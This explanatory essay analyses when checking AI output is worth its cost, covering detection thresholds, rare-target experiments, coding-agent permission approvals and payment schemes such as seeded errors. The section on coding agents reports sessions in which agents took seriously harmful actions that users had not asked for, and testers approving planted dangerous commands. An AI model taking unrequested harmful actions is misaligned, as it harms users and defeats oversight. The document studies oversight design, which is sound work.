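Looking at a payment doesn't settle whether it is right. The company name on the invoice may differ slightly from the one in the payment file, and this could be a mistake or just an abbreviation. Signal detection theory, which engineers first worked out for radar, gives the best rule for such cases. The clerk should ask how probable the discrepancy would be if the payment were wrong, and divide that by how probable it would be if the payment were right. She should flag the payment when this evidence ratio exceeds

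((1 − p)/p) × (K/L),

where K is again the cost of a false correction.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Before she looks, the odds that the payment is wrong are p/(1 − p). The evidence multiplies these odds by the evidence ratio. Flagging saves L if the payment is wrong and costs K if it is right, so flagging is worthwhile when the new odds exceed K/L. Rearranging gives the threshold.

The first factor is 9 when the error rate is 10%, 99 when it is 1% and 999 when it is 0.1%, so the same discrepancy is less convincing when the AI is more accurate. With the clerk's figures of $200 for K and $10,000 for L, K/L is 0.02. At an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.18, so she should flag a payment even if the evidence mildly suggests it is correct. At 0.1%, the threshold is about 20, so she should flag a payment only if the evidence is at least twenty times as probable with an error as without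 one.

How many errors this causes her to make depends on how clear the evidence is. The table assumes that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for right payments and another for wrong ones, with the same spread and peaks two standard deviations apart.

| Error rate (p) | Evidence ratio needed | Errors missed | Correct payments flagged | Missed errors per 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
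| 10% | 0.18 | 3% | 44% | 32 |
| 1% | 2 | 26% | 9% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 69% | 0.6% | 7 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 95% | 0.01% | 1 |

This clerk looks at every payment with equal care and makes the best use of what she sees. She still misses 3% of the errors from a poor system and 95% of those from an excellent one. If she flagged more payments, she would catch more errors, but the additional false corrections would cost more than catching those errors would save.

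So d falls as p falls, even if attention and skill stay the same. At an error rate of 0.1% and d = 0.8, the clerk gained $3 from each check. With evidence of this quality, she catches only 31% of errors at that rate. This saves $3.10 per payment, but false corrections cost $1.25 and her time costs $5, so she loses $3.15 on each check. The effect disappears if the evidence is decisive. For example, an account number either matches the invoice or does not, and a mismatch is worth acting on at any error rate in the table.

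### Rare targets and long sessions

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarer, they also gave up sooner on pictures in which they found nothing. They had no automatic aid, so over-trust in a machine cannot explain the misses.

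An ideal observer would also miss more tools as they became rarer. Suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that the observer makes each error 7% of the time when half of the pictures contain a tool. On the bell-curve model, the observer would then miss about 23% of tools when 10% of pictures contain one, and 53% when 1% do. The volunteers' miss rate rose less than that. This agrees with older laboratory work, in which people shift their threshold in the right direction when targets become rarer, but not far enough to maximize correct answers.

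In baggage or cancer screening, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad, its greater harm offsets the rarity of targets in the threshold at a prevalence of 1%, and the ideal observer still misses only 7% of them. A screener who misses 30% is then far too reluctant to report a target. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to make people less reluctant, and most failed. The one that worked was brief practice with many targets and full feedback, which is similar to seeding errors.

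Other researchers questioned how serious the problem is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer, and most of the effect vanished. Many of the misses were apparently hasty key presses that people noticed at once. Using harder pictures, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then showed what they state in their title, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*.

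The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a screening programme over several months. Cancer is very rare in such work. The radiologists, who were skilled and knew the stakes, missed 30% of the added cancers during normal work, but only 12% when they read the same set in a laboratory session. The error rates of interest for AI are often even lower than the rate of cancer in screening. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs found that players of a phone game about airport security missed most of the items that appeared in fewer than about 0.15% of bags.

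All of these tasks involve looking at pictures. A wrong citation in a brief may be easier to recognize once someone looks it up, so the miss rates should not be applied directly to citation checking. The experiments do show that a firm can't assume a value of d measured when errors are common will hold when they are rare.

Loss of vigilance over a session is a separate effect, and the evidence for it is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Grier et al. (2003) argued that people miss rare signals more because prolonged effort drains their capacity than because they get bored and stop trying, as Bainbridge's half-hour limit might suggest. On their account, watching for rare events is hard work that leaves people tired, restless and with headaches. If they are right, telling people to try harder will not help much.

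However, *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* reports only a small decline in vigilance on a task that required judgement as well as perception. Over time, participants had more mental lapses and became less inclined to guess that a target was present, but their judgements also became less noisy, and these changes partly cancelled out. Much checking of AI output requires similar judgement, so it may suffer less from long sessions than radar watching does, though one laboratory task is weak evidence for this.

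### AI of known quality

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, is a good test of the basic argument because participants used AI systems with different error rates and knew which one they had. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, he asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly gave them either no AI or recommendations from an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and told them which before they started. The recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system, and they made better decisions.

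Dell'Acqua's interpretation is close to the argument examined here. As the AI gets better, people have less reason to make an effort, and they "fall asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on recruiting at the job site Jobindex, notes a result of his that fits this argument less well. The recruiters who benefited from the worse AI were the more experienced ones, and with the better AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

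The economist Jason Collins drew a different conclusion from the accuracy figures. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the working paper that recruiters judged 72.3% of applications correctly without AI, 75.4% with the 75% system and 74.4% with the 85% system. The two groups with AI differed by one percentage point, but the group with the better AI fell more than ten points short of the 85% it would have reached by accepting every recommendation. Those recruiters must have overruled a correct recommendation in at least a tenth of cases, so by this measure they were interfering too much. The group with the worse AI put in extra effort but was only roughly as accurate as that AI would have been alone.

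Collins also doubted that the headline result would replicate. Dell'Acqua's preregistered measure was the recruiters' confidence in their decisions, and the difference in confidence only just reached statistical significance after he added some controls. The descriptions of the two systems also differed in more than the percentages. One system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", and any of these words could have caused the effect. Collins was more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which matter most for the argument.

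Of the human experiments discussed here, Dell'Acqua's comes closest to separating a justified reduction in checking from over-trust, because he varied the AI's error rate and told people what it was, though he did not vary the stakes. By Collins's figures, recruiters were right to give the better AI less scrutiny, but they would have done better by following its advice. The result shows that people can make a good system's decisions worse while checking it less, not that they check a very good system too little.

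*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants that varied the effort and reward of checking. A simulated AI suggested the exit of a maze, and people could accept the suggestion or trace the path themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions when the maze was hard to trace. An explanation reduced this when it made the suggestion easier to verify, but not when it took as much effort as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

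The expression p·d·L − c predicts these responses to changes in c and L. They are evidence against the view that people follow machines because of a fixed bias that incentives can't change, but they don't establish that people check the right amount. Someone who believes the AI is never wrong has no reason to respond to a bonus, but someone who believes it errs half as often as it does will respond and still check too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy along with the costs, so their studies cannot show how far off the participants' beliefs were.

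### Approving the actions of coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents now decide throughout the day whether to check the agents' work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could instead let it approve its own actions, and interrupt it when something went wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when needed. The rise in interruptions is partly automatic, because a user who approves every step has little need to interrupt.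 An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

Evidence is mixed on whether the decline in approvals follows the error rate. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which is the direction the formula predicts. Across all users, though, the longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly and did not jump when a better model came out. People seem to adjust more to their own accumulated experience than to the system's current accuracy. That is sensible for someone who can't observe p, but their beliefs will lag when the system changes, which could be dangerous if a new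 version were worse at something.

On Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human involvement accompanies 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, even though errors on complex tasks are presumably more frequent and more damaging. Checking a complex task step by step takes more work, which may explain the gap, but complex tasks may also come from more experienced users. Anthropic could not separate these explanations. Claude made the classifications, and the data cover only activity on Anthropic's interface, so they omit any later review by the customer.

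Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic took this as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Clicking without reading could even be justified. Suppose reading a command takes ten seconds, a dangerous command would destroy a day's work, and the user recognizes four in five dangerous commands. Reading then saves time on average only when more than about one command in 2,300 is dangerous.

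According to the announcement, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The same people who approve single commands with little thought evidently do scrutinize the agent when disagreement is likely and one decision affects all the work that follows. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Loss of vigilance can explain why tired people click "yes", but it can't account for deliberately changing the settings to stop being asked, except perhaps as the reason for that choice. It is unclear whether these users have estimated the error rate correctly.

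Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who understood it to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen fifty or more requests. The commands were recognizable from their text, since Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of them.

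A catch rate of 13.6% is very low, but the testers had little to lose. They were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and did not know that Anthropic was measuring their approvals. If L is close to zero, approving everything is the rational policy. Professionals guarding their own company's database might well do better. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, and the risk of the work may have influenced their choice. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, which makes independent replication more desirable.

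At least three things could explain the drop from 17% to 5%. The testers may have tired, fallen into the habit of expecting safe commands, as in the search experiments, or learned from what they saw. Someone who starts by treating every possible rate of dangerous commands as equally likely should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 7 after five harmless commands and at 1 in 52 after fifty. A reviewer who reasons this way will relax as the session goes on, even without any lapse of attention. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, so slower or less careful testers may also be overrepresented among the late cases. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have had to ask the testers how many dangerous commands they expected and pay some of them for catching one.

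Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more critical of the same habits. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. Drawing on interviews and other studies, they report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell et al. consider these shortcuts practical but inadequate. In the formula, they are low-effort checks with a lower d, and whether they are good enough depends on how many errors the tests miss, which the developers may not know.

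Mitchell and colleagues' main claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", extends to AI agents Bainbridge's point that unused skills decay. They wrote a position paper and tested none of this themselves. Much of the work they cite concerns critical thinking and skill in general, and was not designed to test whether people were checking less than the error rate and stakes warranted.

### Can a more reliable system do more harm?

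People sometimes go further and argue that, because of complacency, better automation can lead to more accidents. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, describes a range of reliability in which a system that works 99.99% of the time can be worse than one that works 99%, because its users have stopped paying attention.

A more reliable system can be less safe if people stop checking it, but only if they checked the less reliable one very well. A system that is 99% reliable makes one error in 100 cases. One that is 99.99% reliable makes one in 10,000, and all of those get through if nobody checks. For the first system to be safer, its users must catch more than 99% of its errors. An alert driver might do that with a car that drifts out of its lane every few miles, since the errors are obvious and she is already watching the road.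 Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous commands at their best. If reviewers like these stopped checking altogether, a system with an error rate a fifth lower would still let fewer errors through, and it would be safer if each error did the same damage as before.

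## Paying people to keep checking

When a bad payment goes out, the firm loses $10,000, but the clerk may lose nothing. The firm would pay for her time if it could see her compare each payment with its invoice. But a payment she checked looks the same afterwards as one she approved without checking, and with an accurate AI both are almost always right. The firm therefore has to pay for something it can observe, such as correct payments. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principal (the firm) depends on effort it cannot observe from the agent (the clerk).

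### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that getting people to check AI output carefully costs more as the AI improves. Workers realize that careful review is unlikely to turn up an error, so they need more pay to keep doing it. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon said the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

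A simple model shows how high. A worker earns w for each correct output and nothing for a wrong one. She chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also her probability of finding and correcting an error that is there, so it plays the role of d. Effort costs her e²/2. The output is correct if the AI was right or if she fixed its mistake, so her expected payoff is

w(1 − p + p·e) − e²/2.

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate w·p and her cost at the rate e. She stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, at e = w·p.

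To keep e at 0.5, the firm must pay 5 per correct output when the error rate is 10%, 50 when it is 1% and 500 when it is 0.1%. Her effort costs her only 0.125 per output at all three error rates. At an error rate of 0.1%, she earns almost 500 per output on average, nearly all of it for outputs the AI got right without her.

According to Wharton's summary of the paper, a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption of the AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. All three can happen in the simple model. Suppose amounts are in dollars, an escaped error costs $10,000, and the firm sets w to minimize pay plus losses.

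- With a 10% error rate, it pays $10 per correct output. The worker makes full effort, no errors escape, and the total cost is $10 per output.
- With a 1% error rate, the best it can do is pay $50 per correct output. Half the errors still escape, and the total cost is $99.75.
- With a 0.1% error rate, it pays nothing for checking and loses $10 per output to errors.

If the firm can get the work done by hand for $30, it should refuse the AI that errs 1% of the time, although it would accept the one that errs 10% of the time. The AI that errs 0.1% of the time is good enough to use unchecked. In this example, the paradox occurs only in the middle range of accuracy, because the firm's total cost falls again once the AI is accurate enough to use without checking.

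The idea that a weaker AI may be preferable is older. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues on how giving AI systems too much authority can reduce people's motivation.

This decline in checking has a different cause from the one in the basic argument. At an error rate of 0.1%, an effort of 0.5 saves $5 per output and costs the worker 12.5 cents. Checking is worth forty times the effort, but the firm won't pay for it because it would have to pay $500. Most of that would be what economists call a rent, meaning pay beyond what compensates the worker for her effort. The rent is not wasted, since the worker receives it, but worthwhile checks don't happen because the firm won't pay it.

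Other economists have derived similar rents from different models. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, consider a worker who can be careful or careless and whom the firm cannot pay less than zero. To make her careful, the firm must offer a reward for success of at least the extra cost of care divided by the chance that careless work fails. If care costs $5 and careless work fails 1% of the time, the reward must be at least $500. In their main model, AI raises the required reward by making merely satisfactory work easier, not by making failure rarer. They conclude that firms may replace well-paid, careful jobs with low-paid, careless ones even when the careful jobs create more value. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can raise these workers' rents because an investment becomes more likely to succeed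 even if the worker shirks. These results are theoretical and don't show how much real employers overpay.

### Can a cleverer payment rule avoid the problem?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, studied payments that depend only on whether submitted outputs are correct. They proved that if pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the worker cares only about average pay, keeping effort above a fixed level requires an expected payment of at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. A fixed payment per correct output is one example of linear pay.

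Their more general theorem allows any payment rule in which more correct outputs never reduce pay. The firm may reward a worker's overall accuracy, compare her answers with other people's, or check a random sample. The expected payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but its lower bound grows much more slowly. For a worker who cares only about average pay, that bound is C·log(1/p), which triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the bound of C/p rises a hundredfold.

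Random sampling is the usual way to keep people honest, but the reward for checking still shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate. If the firm samples a payment that the AI got right, the clerk passes whether or not she looked at it. Her effort affects the result only when the sampled payment contained an AI error, which happens less often as accuracy rises.

The general theorem assumes that one payment rule must sustain the effort at every error rate. A firm that changes the rule as its AI improves can do much better. For example, suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the firm pays $824 for each batch of 1,000 outputs with no errors. The worker in the simple model would again choose an effort of 0.5. About 61% of her batches would qualify, and her pay would average 50 cents per output instead of $500. If the error rate fell tenfold, the firm could make the batches ten times as large and still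 pay about 50 cents per output. This is difficult in practice because the firm has to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were right, and the worker gets nothing for almost 40% of her batches, mostly through bad luck.

Both theorems also assume that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine the worker for each escaped error, it would rarely collect the fine, so the threat would cost either side little on average. The threat of dismissal works similarly. At an error rate of 0.1%, the clerk will make her $5 checks if she would lose her job over one bad payment and the job is worth at least $6,250 more to her than the alternatives. At 0.01%, the job would have to be worth $62,500 more. As the error rate keeps falling, the required loss eventually exceeds anything she has to lose. Until then, an ordinary salaried job may provide more motivation than a model of pay per correct output predicts.

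### Rewarding people for finding planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors instead of relying on the AI's natural ones. On each task, the firm secretly shows the worker a deliberately wrong output with probability ρ. The firm already knows the right answer, and it pays her a bonus b if she corrects the planted error. She knows ρ and b but not which outputs contain planted errors.

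In the simple model, her expected bonus is ρ·b·e, where ρ is the seeding rate, b is the bonus and e is her effort, so she chooses e = ρ·b. With a seeding rate of 2% and a bonus of 25, her effort is 0.5 and her expected bonus is 0.02 × 25 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, whatever the AI's error rate.

A bounty on real errors would cost the same on average. At an error rate of 0.1%, the firm could offer $500 for each AI error the worker corrected. She would choose an effort of 0.5 and earn an average of 25 cents per output. The theorems don't rule this out, because the bounty depends on the AI's original mistake as well as the final output. But she would collect it only about once in 2,000 outputs, and the firm would have to raise it whenever the AI improved. With seeded errors, she collects $25 about once in 100 outputs. People who dislike gambling should prefer these smaller, more frequent payments,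 which also give them regular proof that careful checking pays.

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of seeded errors. The firm can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do at scale but may produce unnatural mistakes, or it can reuse real AI errors that people caught in the past. In their labelling experiments, seeding cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% for survey data and 70% for protein data. These savings depend on seeded errors motivating real people, which the experiments could not test because the workers were simulated and responded to the bonus as the model assumes.

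### Fictional bombs at the airport

Airports have planted errors for years, using a method called threat image projection. Many X-ray machines occasionally add a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the item learns immediately that it was fictional. The system also records what share of these images each screener catches. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, so their incentive is to keep their job rather than to earn a bonus.

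It is hard to establish whether this helps screeners find real bombs, because real bombs are too rare at working checkpoints for anyone to measure how often screeners catch them. Maguire and Dunn wrote a US test plan to assess whether the method improves and maintains the detection of explosives, but most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeds reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the real trials. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback to the 250 real ones. It made little difference whether the added trials came in one burst or were scattered among the others. The students also spent longer on displays without a target, about 3.0 seconds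 instead of 2.8, and false alarms stayed rare.

That result is encouraging, but the scattered version raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%, and a firm that seeds only 2% of its outputs may see a much smaller effect. The students took part for course credit, so the study shows that seeds can improve attention without a bonus, but not that a bonus increases effort. Further experiments suggested that seeds work by making targets seem more common and drawing attention to similar-looking items. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, seeding helped mainly with the letter that appeared more often among the seeds.

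Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the bursts of practice that worked for Wolfe and colleagues also raised false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen each image. A second screener is expensive, though, so inserting targets could still be better value if it made screening nearly as sensitive.

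### What seeded errors can get wrong

Seeding fails if the worker can tell which errors are planted. Suppose she recognizes four out of five seeds at a glance and corrects those for the bonus. Any other output now has only a 0.4% chance of being a seed, so her effort on it falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. Her catch rate on real errors falls to 10%, but the firm sees her catch rate on seeds rise from 50% to 82% and would probably think the scheme was a success. It also pays her more, 41 cents per output instead of 25.

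Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive disappears if workers can identify every seed before making any effort. They consider this unlikely when the seeds are genuine past errors, or when finding a mistake is most of the work, as in proofreading. They also simulated a much milder version of the problem, in which workers thought ordinary outputs were 20% less likely to be seeds than the true seeding rate. The method lost some of its advantage but still beat the alternatives.

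Airport screeners notice some fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images, and the screeners rated about a third as unrealistic. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay in plain view, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put them. Screeners rated 65% of the images of loose items in a tray as unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

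The effect on catch rates seems to be small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested 83 screeners and found that threats at odd angles to the other items were easier to spot. They estimated that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. Even so, planted threats may be easier to catch than real ones. Screeners typically miss 10% to 20% of planted threats, whereas *Individual differences* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The conditions probably differed, but a firm should be wary of treating the catch rate on seeds as d.

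Scoring individuals is also difficult. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling a lot of data and using a large, representative library of threats. If a clerk reviews 1,000 payments a month and 2% are seeded, she sees 20 seeds. Even if she catches 80% of seeds in the long run, her monthly score will often vary between 60% and 95% by chance.

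Real AI errors may also differ from the seeded ones. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer who has practised on swapped digits will get better at spotting swapped digits, but perhaps not at noticing a plausible figure from the wrong quarter. Reusing past AI errors as seeds helps, but only errors that somebody caught can be reused, so the kind that everyone misses is left out. Past errors also come from older systems, and a very accurate new one, like the drafting model in Lijo's experiment, may supply almost no new ones.

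Seeds can also cause false corrections, which Yin and colleagues' model leaves out. Suppose the real error rate is 0.01%, the firm seeds 2% of payments, and the clerk treats seeded and real errors alike. She should be as suspicious as if one payment in fifty were wrong. With evidence as ambiguous as in the earlier bell-curve example, she would flag about one correct payment in six. At $200 each, these false corrections would cost the firm over $30 per payment on average, far more than the $1 it expects to lose to AI errors if nobody checks. A bonus for catches with no penalty for false corrections would make her flag even more. This problem doesn't arise when a mismatch proves the payment is wrong, as with an account number.

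Finally, the firm has to remove the seeds. A fictional bomb is only an image, but a false payment or a planted bug can do real damage. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are seeded and a worker catches half of the seeds, 100 remain. If the firm failed to remove one of them, it would add as many errors as an AI with an error rate of 0.01% makes in the same number of outputs.

### When the checking is worth buying

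Seeding makes it cheaper to motivate a worker but doesn't make her checks more useful, so the firm should still compare the loss those checks prevent, p·e·L, with everything it pays for them. The table makes this comparison for an effort of 0.5 and a loss of $10,000 per error.

| Error rate (p) | Loss avoided per output (p·e·L) | Expected pay, per correct output | Expected pay, seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
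| 10% | $500 | $4.75 | $0.25 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | $5 | about $500 | $0.25 |
| 0.01% | $0.50 | about $5,000 | $0.25 |
| 0.001% | $0.05 | about $50,000 | $0.25 |

If the firm pays for correct outputs, this amount of checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 1%. With seeded errors, it remains worthwhile down to 0.005%, or one error in 20,000 outputs. Between these two rates, seeding can preserve checks that the contracting problem would have eliminated.

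The table leaves out the cost of preparing, tracking and removing seeds. At $20 per seed and a 2% seeding rate, this adds 40 cents per output and moves the break-even rate to about one in 7,700. In the model, the firm could save money by using fewer seeds with larger bonuses, since effort depends only on the product ρ·b. But rare seeds bring back the problems of large, infrequent rewards and of people missing what they seldom see.

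The firm may also choose to buy less effort as the AI improves, even if it could get as much as it wanted. If seeds cost nothing to make, the most profitable effort in this model is p·L/2, up to a maximum of 1. It falls from 0.5 at an error rate of 0.01% to 0.05 at 0.001%.

Many checks can't shrink like this. The clerk's comparison takes $5 of her time and finds 80% of errors. With 2% seeding, a bonus of $312.50 for each seed she catches just covers her time, and it costs the firm an average of $5 per payment. At an error rate of 0.1%, each check saves the firm an average of $8, so the firm should buy the checks if each seed costs less than about $150. At 0.01%, the bonus would still keep her checking carefully, but the firm would spend $5 per check to save an average of 80 cents.

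## Larger tasks, more outputs and harder errors

The clerk's break-even rate is one wrong payment in 1,600 if a wrong payment costs $10,000, a check costs $5 and she spots four errors in five. All three figures may change as AI improves. A firm that trusts its payment system may let it handle larger payments, or many more of them, and the mistakes a better system still makes may be harder to spot. Some of these changes make a check more valuable and others less.

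### Do the stakes rise as fast as errors fall?

The table shows the clerk's gain from a $5 check if, with each tenfold fall in the error rate p, the loss per error L stays at $10,000, triples, or rises tenfold.

| Error rate (p) | L stays fixed | L triples each time | L rises tenfold each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 0.1% | $3 | $19 | $75 |
| 0.01% | −$4.20 | $2.20 | $75 |
| 0.001% | −$4.92 | −$2.84 | $75 |

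Tripling the stakes each time only delays when checking stops. In the last column checking never stops, but by the bottom row a wrong payment has to cost $10 million.

People seem to be giving AI agents more power to cause damage. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Some only let an agent read or analyse data, while "action" tools let it change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of tool use. If only action tools can cause losses, errors are equally common with every tool, and the average loss from an action-tool error has not changed, this shift multiplied the average loss per error by about 2.4. That would offset a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.42%, but not a tenfold fall.

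Stein inferred use from downloads, which are a rough guide because they don't show whether anybody ran the tools. Software work makes up 90% of the downloads but only about half of agents' tool calls on Anthropic's API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Most action tools support work of medium importance, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

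Other evidence suggests that stakes don't always rise. The March edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* (2026) valued the tasks people bring to Claude by the hourly wage of workers who normally do them. On the consumer site, the average fell from $49.30 to $47.90 in three months, mostly because people asked more simple factual questions and coding moved elsewhere. Among API customers, the average has risen since the first edition, and automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled their share of activity in three months. People also choose stronger models more often for better-paid work. For each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, the share of conversations using Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, is 1.5 percentage points higher on the consumer site and 2.8 points higher on the API. These differences are small, and a wage is a poor measure of how much harm an error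 would do.

In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people stay more involved when the work is worth more. Conversations about the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about the worst-paid third. But people's involvement also depends on which product they use. A typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A bad blog post presumably does about as much harm either way, so L can't explain the difference.

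Many people prefer to keep consequential decisions for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults, who often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept approval or the final decision. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) let an agent find files and make plans freely, but wanted to confirm before it sent an email. Such preferences may not hold for long. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how permissions that users grant for one purpose can gradually extend to others, in which case L rises without anyone deciding to raise it. None of these sources measured losses and error rates on the same tasks, so they can't establish whether L keeps pace with p.

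Longer tasks complicate the comparison because they raise p as well. Anthropic cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, showing that longer tasks are harder for models to complete. If each step has a small probability q of going wrong, the probability that a task of n steps contains an error is about n·q. When q falls tenfold and people hand over tasks ten times as long, p stays the same. But checking ten times as many steps takes about ten times as much work, so the result depends on how much of the task one error ruins.

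Suppose a ten-step task has q = 0.1%, an error costs $10,000, and checking each step costs $5. With d = 0.8, a full check costs $50 and saves about $80. If q then falls to 0.01% and the task grows to 100 steps, a full check costs $500. If one bad step ruins the whole task and therefore costs $100,000, the check saves about $800, which is the same saving per dollar as before. If a bad step still costs $10,000, the check saves only about $80 and is no longer worthwhile.

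### More outputs and the same break-even rate

A more accurate AI may also do more work. Suppose the firm's old system prepared 1,000 payments a day with an error rate of 1%, and its new one prepares 20,000 a day with an error rate of 0.1%. Errors rise from 10 to 20 a day, so the potential loss doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 a day. Yet the expected loss that each check avoids falls tenfold, from $80 to $8.

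Checking all n payments yields a net gain of n·(p·d·L − c). Volume multiplies the benefit and the cost equally, so it can't make a losing check worthwhile. If the firm grew to 200,000 payments a day with an error rate of 0.01%, it would still face 20 errors a day. Those errors are a good reason to worry about the system's total harm, but checking every payment to find them would save $160,000 and cost $1 million.

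This assumes that losses simply add up. If a bank would forgive two wrong payments in a day but close the firm's account after twenty, the later errors cost more than the earlier ones. Higher volume then raises L and lowers the break-even rate.

Fixed working hours also limit how many payments reviewers can check. If they have time for 1,000 checks a day, they could check every payment from the old system and catch 8 of the 10 errors, missing 2. They could check only one in twenty payments from the new system, so they would catch 0.8 of the 20 errors on average and miss 19.2. If they spread their time over all the new system's payments, d would drop to about 8% on the exponential curve for search, and they would catch slightly more, about 1.5 errors a day.

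Each of the 19,000 skipped checks would have gained the firm $3, so it should hire more reviewers if it can. If it can't, it pays the same wages whatever the reviewers check, so the cost of checking a payment is the loss they could have prevented by checking something else. If the same few minutes spent on a contract would avoid an expected loss of $50, the break-even error rate for payments rises from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 160.

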